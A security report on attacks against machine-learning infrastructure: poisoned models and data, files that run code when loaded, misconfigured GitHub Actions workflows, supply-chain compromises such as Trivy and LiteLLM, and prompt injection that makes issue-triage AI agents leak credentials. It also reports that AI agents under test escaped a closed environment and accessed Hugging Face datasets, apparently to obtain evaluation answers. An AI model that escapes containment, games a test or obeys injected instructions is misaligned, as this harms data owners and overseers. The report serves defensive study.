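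Checking the model file's integrity would not reveal the tampering, because the file would be exactly the one the training job produced. The evaluation might not reveal it either if the company takes its test transactions from the same table. Those transactions would carry the same false labels, so a model that lets the frauds through would score better.

Poisoned data is also harder to remove than a replaced file. If the model is retrained every night, restoring last week's version works only until the next training run, so the company has to find the altered rows. To find them, it needs a record of who changed them or an older copy of the table that the intruder could not reach. It also has to decide which of the past weeks' models to distrust.

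### Testing whether anyone would notice

With the first study, IBM released MLOKit, a free tool that carries out these attacks through the platforms' own APIs. Security teams can use it to simulate a theft on their own systems and check whether it triggers an alert. Hawkins and Thompson wanted such a test partly because hardly anyone had published rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. According to *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), the slides from a conference talk by Hawkins, the first version came out in January 2025 and the next in June, when the tool grew to cover five platforms and nine functions, including model poisoning.

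Attackers can download MLOKit too. It needs working credentials and mostly automates requests that a person could send by hand, so it saves them time but doesn't give them a new way in.

Hawkins's rule for SageMaker flags an account that, from one IP address and within 24 hours, lists the models, looks up the details of one, checks whether the storage keeps old versions, and downloads files. If the account also uploads files, another rule flags that a model may have been replaced. The Azure ML rule similarly combines storage logs with records of who looked up models. Both platforms' rules caught the team's own attacks.

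Hawkins reports no false-alarm rate, and a data scientist updating a model may well produce the same sequence. An attacker could avoid the SageMaker rules by spreading the work over two days. For MLflow, one suggested filter searches the server's log for MLOKit's name. This will confirm that a practice attack with MLOKit showed up in the log, but it won't catch an intruder who uses different software.

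The rules also depend on logs that the operator may not have. An MLflow server needs extra settings at start-up to record requests properly, and Hawkins and Thompson advise Vertex AI customers to turn on logging of data access. A company that turns on logging only after a break-in may never learn which models the intruder copied.

### Files that run code

In 2024, JFrog divided the weaknesses of MLOps platforms into inherent and implementation vulnerabilities. Inherent vulnerabilities come from the formats and processes a technology relies on. They usually have no patch or CVE entry, so users may not know about them. Implementation vulnerabilities are faults in a particular product, which its maker can fix. JFrog's study led to more than 20 CVE entries.

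Some model formats are designed so that loading a file can run code stored in it. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands, so loading a malicious file runs the attacker's code. Other formats have the same weakness. JFrog altered a model in Keras H5, a format used by a popular machine-learning library, so that loading it opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's code.

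An attacker can spread malicious code through a company's models without starting with any access to its systems. In a scenario from JFrog, the attacker uploads an attractive model containing hidden code to Hugging Face, and a data scientist downloads it. The code uses the data scientist's credentials to enter the company's registry and adds itself to every model there. Any server or colleague that loads one of those models also runs the code. JFrog demonstrated the separate parts of this chain but does not report seeing the full chain in a real attack.

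Datasets could carry code too. When Hugging Face's Datasets library loaded a dataset from the site, it would by default run a script stored beside the data. Jupyter, the notebook program many data scientists use, displays output as part of a web page, and scripts in that page can make the notebook run Python. JFrog found that MLflow failed to filter text from recipes, which are settings files that should be harmless. In most web software this flaw would affect only the user's browser, but in Jupyter it let the recipe's author run code on the machine hosting the notebook.

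JFrog counts the lack of a login requirement as an implementation vulnerability. In their default configurations, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone on the network run code. JFrog thought such faults should have CVE entries, but most did not.

Poor separation between models can also let an attacker steal or alter them. On KServe, a serving platform, a malicious model could run code only in its own container and could not reach other models unless it also exploited a flaw to break out. Seldon Core loaded all its models into one container, so a malicious model could copy or alter the others. If the payments company used that version of Seldon Core and let analysts upload a model for a weekly report, an analyst could change the fraud model without permission to edit it.

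JFrog also counted 38 high or critical CVEs for MLflow in two years, far more than for Jenkins, an older build server. It attributed this to MLOps tools being new and AI experts usually not being security experts. That is plausible, but the count also depends on how many researchers were looking for flaws, and many were drawn to the new AI tools.

Since version 2.20.0, released in mid-2024, the Datasets library runs a dataset's script only if the user explicitly allows it. JFrog released a Jupyter extension that isolates scripts in a notebook's output. JFrog had listed Ray's lack of a login among the implementation faults, but Ray now has one. Model files remain a weakness wherever companies still load the old formats. JFrog advises using formats such as Safetensors, which do not run code when loaded, and scanning any other files before use.

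Malicious datasets remained a danger in some systems after the change to the Datasets library. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used one in July 2026 to run code on one of the company's processing machines. The dataset exploited both a loader that ran remote code and a flaw in how the system handled configuration text. From that machine, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since blocked both ways of running code.

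### What intruders have taken from real companies

Reports of break-ins mostly describe crimes other than stealing or tampering with models and training data. The ShadowRay attackers mined cryptocurrency, and the intruders on LiteLLM and RAGFlow servers collected API keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes three patterns of attack on decoy AI services: running code through MCP servers, sending blind prompt injections (hidden instructions to a language model), and stealing credentials from memory. None of these involves stealing a model, but the decoys presumably held no models worth stealing.

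Criminals now make quick money by stealing keys for commercial language models and reselling access, leaving the victim with the bill. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google's investigators on fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and about $1 million in total at some organisations. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and added three more by 3 November. They link the series of attacks to large-scale LLMjacking.

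The clearest documented case of intruders reaching customers' models involves Fireworks AI, a company on that list that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Attackers first used Fireworks' internal credentials, which is how IBM's studies had assumed an attack would start. Later in October, someone broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached those machines too. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

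Accounts of the incident differ on when the attackers took the models and datasets. Claims Journal connects the theft with the first breach. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, says the first breach exposed keys stored for customers' evaluation jobs and the second caused the wider loss of data. It describes the stolen material as fragments of datasets and the weights (the learned numbers) of unfinished models, and says the attackers aimed to steal and resell access to models. They may have taken the datasets and weights simply because they had access to them. None of the reports describes anyone using or selling this material.

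Data that a company keeps about its AI product can also contain credentials that give attackers a way into its software releases. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how a key issued to Fireworks by one of its customers, the coding company Cursor, gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Those records included credentials that nobody had removed, which led to a tampered programming extension in the cache of Cursor's marketplace.

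Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the stolen data included transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI assistant. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label identifying the customer. Notion still advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

In the Hugging Face break-in, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing accessed a limited set of internal datasets, and data may have been the purpose of the attack. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Fortune (2026). This is a documented but atypical case of data theft from an AI platform.

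Real attackers have also hidden code in model files. Hawkins and Thompson mention more than 100 models on Hugging Face that contained code for remote control, and JFrog has seen attackers target data scientists this way. These cases confirm that loading a stranger's model is dangerous, but they involve files on a public site and do not show an intruder replacing a model inside a company's registry.

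### Why reports of altered models are missing

None of these incident reports describes an intruder who changed a company's model or training data to alter the model's decisions. Attackers' aims probably explain much of this. Cryptocurrency mining works on any cluster, and a stolen API key is easy to resell. An altered fraud-detection model is valuable mainly to someone who plans to commit card fraud against that company and understands how it trains the model. Even the ShadowRay attackers, who could have overwritten some victims' published models, are known only for mining and other ordinary crime.

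The other explanation is that victims do not notice the tampering. Mining slows down machines and raises the electricity or cloud bill, and a resold key produces charges that the accounts department will question, but an altered model keeps answering requests as before. CloudSEK, a security company, argues that an adversary could corrupt training data or swap a model without leaving the traditional signs of an intrusion. Such an attack can still leave evidence, since storage logs can record the upload and a hash will reveal the changed file. To find the tampering, however, somebody must have kept the logs and hashes and must check them.

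Theft is easy to miss as well, because the owner still has the model afterwards. Uber lost driver's licence data in the Fireworks breach when an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials, and David reports that its alerts never went off. Even a company that knows about a break-in may need time to work out what the intruder took. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November about the theft of a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. On 6 November it warned that customers' data might be involved, and it did not confirm the final list until 8 November.

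The Fireworks case shows that intruders with valid credentials do reach models and datasets, much as IBM predicted, and companies have probably suffered more such thefts than they have reported. The lack of cases in which intruders altered models or data suggests that few criminals have tried this so far, but the evidence would be stronger if victims routinely checked for tampering. Hugging Face checked after its break-in, found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Microsoft's accounts of the three break-ins it investigated mention no comparable check of models.

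At the payments company, the first sign of an altered model would probably be a small rise in fraud at one merchant. The company retrains the model every night because criminals change their methods, so the fraud team might well conclude that this had caused the rise.

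## Build workflows that run outsiders' code

An attacker may be able to change the payments company's fraud model without logging in to any of its systems. Suppose the company publishes the library that computes the model's inputs as open source on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can then propose a change, and GitHub Actions runs the proposed code to test it. If the test has access to the credentials for releasing the library, the attacker can publish an altered version, which the next nightly training run may install.

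### What a stranger's code can reach

A stranger cannot write to the company's repository, but can edit a copy of it, called a fork, and open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the edit. The project's maintainers want to know whether the edit breaks anything before they spend time reading it, so the test runs code that nobody has reviewed. Its safety depends on what else that code can reach, and most of all on the event that starts the workflow.

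| Event | Who can start it in a public project | Source of the workflow file | What the job can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request, from a fork | Anyone, subject to an approval rule | The stranger's proposal | No secrets, and a read-only token |
| pull_request_target | Anyone | The project's default branch | Secrets, and a token that may be able to write |
| workflow_run | Anyone who can start the workflow it follows | The project's default branch | Secrets, and a token that may be able to write |
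| issues, issue_comment | Anyone who opens an issue or comments on one | The project's default branch | Secrets, and a token that may be able to write |

Under pull_request, an outsider can rewrite the job itself, because the workflow file is part of the pull request. GitHub therefore runs the outsider's job without secrets or write access. But a job without write access cannot label the pull request or comment on it, so GitHub also offers pull_request_target, which runs the project's own workflow with the project's privileges.

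Running a privileged job on a stranger's pull request is safe only if the job runs none of the stranger's code. Some projects have let the job fetch and test the proposed code. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" ("pwn" is slang for taking over a system) and considers it the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. PyPI (2026) finds pull_request_target, the GitHub Actions trigger that starts these privileged jobs, so hard to use securely that it advises projects to avoid it.

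A project can instead split the work between two workflows. The first tests the stranger's code under pull_request, without secrets. When it finishes, workflow_run starts a second, privileged workflow that reads the results and posts a comment. GitHub (2021) suggested this arrangement when it introduced the workflow_run event. The second workflow still has to treat the results as untrusted because the stranger's code produced them.

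Until December 2025, a project could fix a dangerous pull_request_target workflow and still be exposed. GitHub took the workflow file from the branch the pull request targeted, so an attacker could target an old branch that still had the faulty version. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), attackers had exploited this. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the file from the default branch, the main line of the project's code.

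The approval rule determines whether a maintainer has to look at a pull request before its tests run. GitHub introduced it for first-time contributors in April 2021 (GitHub, 2021) and let maintainers choose how widely it applied a few months later. Maintainers can now require approval for every outsider, for people who have never contributed to the project (the default), or only for people who are also new to GitHub. Workflows triggered by pull_request_target start without approval under any of these settings (The Hacker News, 2026).

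Approval also takes up maintainers' time. Apache Iceberg, a project for storing large data tables, chose the loosest option because manual approval was slowing down reviews. Kevin Liu, who announced the change, expected "minimal risk". That is a fair expectation if the tests run without secrets on machines that GitHub wipes afterwards, but not if a project runs them on its own hardware.

Three more settings affect how far an attack can spread:

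- Every job gets a repository token, which expires when the job ends. The workflow can limit it to reading.
- Jobs can save downloaded packages in a cache so that later jobs start faster. Jobs on the default branch share one cache, whatever their privileges.
- GitHub's own runners start clean for each job. A self-hosted runner stays in use by default, so a program left behind by one job can watch the next.

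In its security roadmap, GitHub (2026) concedes that the mix of events, people and permissions produces "configurations that are easy to get wrong".

### PyTorch and TensorFlow

In 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed how these settings together exposed PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, to attack. PyTorch tested code on self-hosted runners, which GitHub advises public projects not to use. AI projects have a particular reason to use them anyway, because many of their tests need more computing power than GitHub's machines offer.

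PyTorch had kept the default approval rule. The researchers fixed a typo in the project's documentation, and once PyTorch accepted the fix, they counted as contributors. Their next pull request contained a workflow they had written. GitHub ran it without approval on three of PyTorch's machines, and it left a remote-control program on each.

That job had no secrets, but the machines later ran PyTorch's own jobs. The researchers waited for a job whose token had write access to the repository and copied the token while the job ran. They used it to delete the logs of their own runs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. With the same token, they could have attached a malicious file for users to download.

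Some of PyTorch's secrets were available only to jobs on GitHub's machines, where the researchers had no program running. But the stolen token let them create a branch and start workflows by hand. They altered a script on their branch and ran a weekly maintenance workflow there, which gave them long-lived tokens for two of PyTorch's bot accounts. These tokens worked on more than 93 repositories. A similar attack gave them Amazon cloud keys with permission to upload PyTorch releases. The researchers think they could also have changed the main branch by using one bot account to propose a change and the other to approve it, but they did not try.

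Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* describes how the same researchers found a nearly identical setup at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Anyone who had already contributed to the project could run code without approval on a persistent runner. Other jobs on that runner used a token with write access and the credential for uploading TensorFlow to PyPI. The researchers did not carry out the attack, because they did not want to disrupt Google's systems. Their evidence came from the project's workflow files and public logs, and Google accepted that the problem was critical.

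In August 2023, the month of the report, Google changed the approval setting so that every pull request from a fork needs approval before its workflows run. Google also made the repository token read-only for jobs on self-hosted runners. An attacker would have to hide malicious code well enough for a maintainer to approve the run, and the code could do less once it ran. Praetorian does not say whether Google also moved the PyPI credential off those runners, and a read-only repository token would not protect that credential.

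PyTorch added other controls around its runners instead of requiring approval for every outsider. Meta, which handled the report, considered the problem mitigated by October 2023. The researchers disagreed at the time and did not later study the new setup closely enough to judge it. The project had already had a warning earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, took over a single PyTorch runner. As of May 2026, GitHub's default still required approval only for first-time contributors, so a project that attaches its own machines to a public repository has to change the setting to cover every outsider.

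### Ultralytics

Attackers soon did to a real AI package what the researchers had only demonstrated. Ultralytics makes YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that many other AI tools depend on. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, four releases of its Python package contained a program that mines cryptocurrency on the user's machine. The releases were available for more than 12 hours in total, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

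Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, traces the attack to two pull requests and a workflow for formatting code. The workflow ran under pull_request_target and inserted the contributor's branch name into a shell command. Whoever opens a pull request chooses that name, so anyone on GitHub could inject a command, just as an analyst could through Airflow's date field.

The attacker then targeted the project's cache, which the release workflow used to build the package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the first malicious releases came out through Ultralytics' normal workflow. Someone who reviewed only the source code would therefore have been unlikely to find the miner.

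Ultralytics' explanation was partly wrong. Its chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote in the company's security advisory that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", the system that records where a package was built. Socket, another security company, reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build that system, rejected the claim because the packages had valid records. PyPI also found no flaw on its side. The records correctly showed that Ultralytics' workflow had built the packages, but they could not show whether the files used in the build had been tampered with.

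The records did help investigators narrow the search to the repository and the build, because they showed that the first releases had come through the project's workflow. The second round of malicious releases had no such records, because the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Ultralytics had already moved to a login that does not need a stored token, but its workflow could still read the old token.

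Ultralytics also struggled to stop the attack. A release meant to fix the problem contained the miner too, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. Users of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool that depends on the package, had been the first to raise the alarm. In the project's public discussion of the incident, quoted by Socket, Khan urged Ultralytics to assume that all its secrets were compromised and replace them.

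Later that month, Ultralytics split its publishing job into separate stages for checking, building, publishing and notification. Its release notes, *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*, present this as a security measure. It can help because the build stage, which runs other people's packages, no longer needs the publishing credential. But if the build still restores a poisoned cache, the publishing stage will upload the result.

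### Amazon Q

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes the code of its Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, and used its own build service, CodeBuild, for the project. In July 2025 an attacker got a repository token from CodeBuild and added malicious code to the extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions, and the malicious code went out automatically in version 1.84.0.

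Researchers had reported the technique to AWS. CodeBuild needs a token to fetch a project's code, and it kept the token in the build environment's memory. If it built pull requests automatically, a stranger could submit one containing code that read the token from memory. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had taken tokens for two of its repositories this way. The token in this case could write as well as read, so an attacker could use it to alter the public project.

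AWS revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It says the malicious code failed because of a syntax error and changed nothing in customers' systems. Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that the code did run on users' machines, though its payload failed. Both accounts could be true if the extension started the attacker's code and the code failed before it did anything. Either way, the attacker's mistake, not any control at AWS, protected users.

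AWS then made the memory harder to read, but warned customers that a contributor's code can use anything in its build environment. It advised them not to build untrusted pull requests automatically. A project can follow that advice, for example, by listing the people whose pull requests may start a build. Wiz looked at how AWS's own projects did this.

Four AWS repositories had such a list of maintainers' GitHub account numbers. But the filter accepted any account number that contained an approved one. If 123456 was on the list, for example, the filter also accepted 991234567. GitHub assigns account numbers in sequence, and Wiz calculated that a new number containing a given six-digit one came up about every five days.

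Wiz obtained a matching account and sent a pull request to AWS's JavaScript library, which AWS also uses in its web console. The pull request fixed a real problem but also hid code that read the build's token from a process that AWS's new memory protection did not cover. The token gave Wiz full administrator rights over the repository. Wiz then stopped and reported the vulnerability.

AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours of the report in August 2025 and found no sign that anyone else had used the gap. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to misconfiguration of four projects, not a fault in CodeBuild. That is accurate for the filters. But AWS also extended the memory protection and let customers require a maintainer's approval before a build, so CodeBuild had made the mistake more dangerous than necessary.

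### How a minor repository can reach a major one

A workflow without secrets or write access can still be dangerous if it shares a cache with a workflow that has them. Khan demonstrated this in December 2025 on Angular, Google's web application framework, and described it under the online name adnanthekhan in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*.

On 10 December, someone added a workflow to the separate repository where the Angular team keeps its development tools. The workflow only printed information about each pull request, but it ran under pull_request_target and, like the one at Ultralytics, put the contributor's branch name into a command. Its token was read-only and it used no secrets, so a reviewer could easily have dismissed the flaw as harmless.

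But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it could write to the cache that the repository's more privileged workflows read. It could not overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. GitHub used to do this about once a day. Since 20 November 2025 it had done so immediately, which let an attacker push out the genuine entries and replace them within a single run.

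Khan did so, and the next day a scheduled workflow that updates the repository's dependencies restored the altered files. Those files sent Khan the access token of the team's bot account.

Each repository has its own cache, so Khan could not use the cache to reach the main Angular repository. The bot's token worked there, but only for minor jobs such as changing labels. The bot also opened pull requests from its own fork to update Angular's dependencies, and the token could alter those pull requests. Angular normally cancelled a maintainer's approval if somebody changed a pull request afterwards, but it made an exception for the bot.

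Khan argued that an attacker could wait for a maintainer to approve one of the bot's updates and then change that update to use a malicious build step. If the maintainers merged it without reviewing it again, the build step would run in the main repository's workflows, where it could steal a key with administrator rights and change Angular itself.

Khan did not test this part, because it would have altered Angular's main branch. This part would work only if the maintainers merged the changed proposal without checking it, which is plausible but not certain for a routine update from their own bot. Google still paid $31,337 for the finding and classified it as a supply-chain compromise. It had disabled the workflow on 12 December, two days after it was added.

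### AI agents that read strangers' text

Maintainers of popular projects receive more bug reports and proposals than they can easily handle, and some now have an AI agent sort them. A workflow gives a language model the text of each new issue or pull request, along with tools for acting on it. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, because a stranger can hide instructions in that text.

Prompt injection resembles the branch-name flaw but is harder to fix. Quoting a branch name keeps the shell from running it, but no equally reliable method exists for a language model. Security therefore depends on who can start the agent, which tools it has and which credentials it can read.

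In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido, Daelman identified the problem in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool. Anyone could open an issue there, and an agent would read it. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change issues and pull requests.

The agent had tools to print text and to view, edit or comment on issues. These were enough to leak its credentials, because the agent could read them and anyone can see an issue in a public repository. In Aikido's test, hidden instructions in an issue made the agent copy credentials into the issue's text. Aikido used a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it exposed no real ones, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

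Daelman reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern but doesn't name them, so nobody outside Aikido can check the number. Aikido also sells a scanner that looks for the pattern. The claim is still plausible, because the pattern needs only a few lines of configuration.

Some agents have this problem only if a maintainer turns off a protection. The ready-made workflow steps for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex start only for users with write access, unless the maintainer lets anyone start them. Codex also restricts the agent's privileges on the runner by default, so a maintainer has to loosen two settings to create the problem. A project that wants the agent's help with strangers' bug reports has a reason to let anyone start it.

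Between October 2025 and February 2026, other researchers reported similar attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent under the name "Comment and Control". According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, the makers paid rewards of $100 to $1,337, and the last fix it lists came in March 2026. A maker's fix can close one route into an agent, but the agent still has any token the project has given it.

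### Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to read and sort every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run commands and change files, which sorting issues hardly requires. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan shows how this combination put Cline's releases at risk.

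Cline had limited the agent's repository token, and the only secret the agent could read directly was its API key for the language model. But the agent shared a cache with the workflow that held the publishing tokens and published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could use the agent to poison the cache and wait for the nightly workflow to run the altered files.

Cline had separate tokens for its test versions, but those tokens could also publish the versions that everyone used. The two stores for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and Cline published both versions under the same name. Its command-line program also used a single package for both.

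Khan confirmed the prompt injection in a copy of the repository, reported it on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company. Cline did not respond until Khan published the findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent and stopped using caches in its publishing workflows. It also tried to replace its tokens and mistakenly believed it had succeeded.

On 11 February, Cline assured Khan that it had revoked all the old tokens. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program, which installed OpenClaw, another open-source program, on users' machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* puts the exposure at about eight hours and says that the package contained no malicious code. OpenClaw was legitimate software, but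 whoever published the package could have used the same access to install anything.

The link between the agent and the stolen token is likely but unproven. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in a way that suggested somebody had poisoned its cache, possibly with a tool that Khan had released publicly. Khan considers the agent the most obvious way in. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the agent's role only as reported.

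Agents have become a standard part of GitHub. In July 2026, GitHub released a preview of controls that let an agent suggest changes to issues and wait for a person to approve them. GitHub (2026) warns that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can also change them directly. A maintainer can prevent this only by removing the permission.

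### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub made two of these mistakes harder to make in June 2026. Version 7 of its checkout step, which most workflows use to fetch code, in common cases refuses to fetch a fork's pull request under pull_request_target. It applies the same check to workflow_run when a pull request started the chain. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can switch the protection off with an option whose name includes "unsafe".

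GitHub also added the protection to older versions of the step in July, slightly later than planned. Workflows that use a floating tag, a version label that GitHub can point at newer code, received it automatically. Maintainers who had fixed their workflows to an exact version to avoid unexpected changes had to upgrade by hand.

The new check does not stop a script that fetches the fork's code by other means, or a workflow triggered by an issue comment. It also would not have stopped the branch-name attacks on Ultralytics and Angular, because the attacker's commands were in the branch name and the workflow could run them without fetching any code.

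The cache change covers more of the documented cases. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that if an outsider can start a workflow on the default branch, that workflow can no longer write to the shared cache. Khan's route through the Angular tools repository and the route from Cline's agent to Cline's publishing tokens would now both fail when writing to the cache, though the agent could still have leaked its own API key.

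Neither change affects a persistent self-hosted runner that accepts pull requests from earlier contributors, which was the weakness at PyTorch and TensorFlow. Organisations can address such risks centrally with a feature that GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, which lets administrators decide which people and events may start workflows and overrides the workflow files. The payments company could, for example, forbid pull_request_target in all its repositories instead of relying on every engineer to avoid it. The company could first run the rule in a trial mode to see which existing workflows it would block.

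Since July, GitHub (2026) has also held workflow runs that look malicious, and they proceed only if someone with write access approves them. This is aimed at attackers who use stolen credentials to add workflows that steal more credentials. Approval requires a logged-in web session, so a stolen access token alone is not enough. GitHub applies the protection automatically, but only to public repositories on its own site. It therefore covers the payments company's published library but not the private repository containing the fraud model.

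## Unpinned dependencies and exposed release credentials

The payments company's private repository accepts no pull requests from strangers, but every day its build runs ready-made build steps and open-source packages that strangers wrote. An attacker who alters any of these gets into the build without contacting the company.

### How a build fetches other people's code

GitHub calls a ready-made build step an action. A workflow names the action's repository and a version, such as v4, and GitHub downloads that code and runs it with the job's access. In *A trust checklist for GitHub Actions*, Houwing (2026) describes naming an action as "an instruction to execute someone else's code". Houwing thinks actions deserve at least as much scrutiny as the packages in a finished product, but finds that they get considerably less.

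The version is usually a floating tag, a label that its owner can later point at different code. Heaton (2026) explains in *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* that GitHub looks up the tag each time the job runs. Two runs of an unchanged workflow can therefore execute different programs. Floating tags are often useful, and many projects automatically received GitHub's new checkout protection through them in July.

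An attacker who gains write access to an action's repository can move its version tags to malicious code. In March 2025, someone took over tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action, and pointed every version tag at a malicious commit. Builds that used the action began printing their secrets into their logs, although nobody had edited their workflow files. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that more than 23,000 repositories were involved and that teams that had pinned the action were unaffected.

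Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version. To pin an action, the workflow identifies it by a 40-character commit hash instead of a tag. The hash is computed from the commit's contents, so the action's owner cannot put different code behind it, as they could by moving a tag.

Packages have a similar problem because Python's installer fetches the newest suitable version each time unless a project specifies otherwise. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and a hash of its file. Listing version numbers alone is not enough, partly because a project could add new files to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Willison (2026).

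### One job, many secrets

A job runs a series of steps on one runner. In the payments company's build, the first step fetches the code, later steps test it and scan it for known vulnerabilities, and the last step uploads the container image. Only the last step needs the key to the image store. But if the operator puts that key in an environment variable for the whole job, every program in the job, including the scanner, can read it.

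GitHub lets a workflow give a secret to a single step, but this offers limited protection because the program that manages the job still holds the secret in memory. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes malicious code that searched this memory on GitHub's own Linux machines, where jobs can act as administrator. On self-hosted runners, the code searched the disk for stored credentials. The company has to run the scan and the upload as separate jobs on separate, clean machines to keep the upload key away from the scanner.

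### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The code that Aqua Security describes came from its own product, Trivy, an open-source scanner that many projects run in their builds to look for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's GitHub setup. Akamai (2026) reports that they used a misconfigured pull_request_target workflow. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as they appeared.

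At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in a workflow, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. They also published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The altered actions stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

The attackers also disguised the change by copying the author, dates and message of each genuine commit to its replacement. An expert could have spotted the forgery because the new commits lacked GitHub's signature, and some were dated 2021 but built on a commit from March 2026. A workflow that runs the code a tag points to doesn't check the signature or compare the dates.

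Aqua Security says it contained the attack at about 20:38 that evening, but users could still get the altered trivy-action until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Docker worked with Aqua Security to remove the images at around 08:00 on 23 March.

One of the builds that ran the altered scanner belonged to LiteLLM, the model gateway. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI with code that stole credentials from the machines that installed it, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three contributing causes:

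- All steps of the build ran on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and shared one environment.
- Permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two stores of container images were in that environment.
- The build did not pin Trivy, so it ran a compromised version.

Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack. Pinning the scanner would have kept an older, clean version in use. Running it in a separate environment would have kept the publishing credentials out of its reach. Short-lived credentials would probably have expired before the attackers could use them, since the attackers published their LiteLLM release more than a day after Docker had removed the last malicious images.

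Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis of PyPI's data by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window. Neither download count measures the number of victims.

PyPI compared the download rate during the attack with LiteLLM's usual rate and estimated that 40–50% of all installations fetched whatever version was newest. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. A company could therefore have installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package without choosing it. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected.

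The malicious code in the altered Trivy actions contained a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a group known for exploiting misconfigured systems, including open Ray dashboards and Redis servers. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible, though the label could have been planted to mislead investigators. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

### OpenAI's signing certificate

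A week after the LiteLLM release, a different attack reached OpenAI's build system through Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. The attacker tricked its lead maintainer using a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to a post-mortem quoted by Openwall (2026). The attacker then gained remote control of the maintainer's computer and stole the login for npm, the JavaScript package registry.

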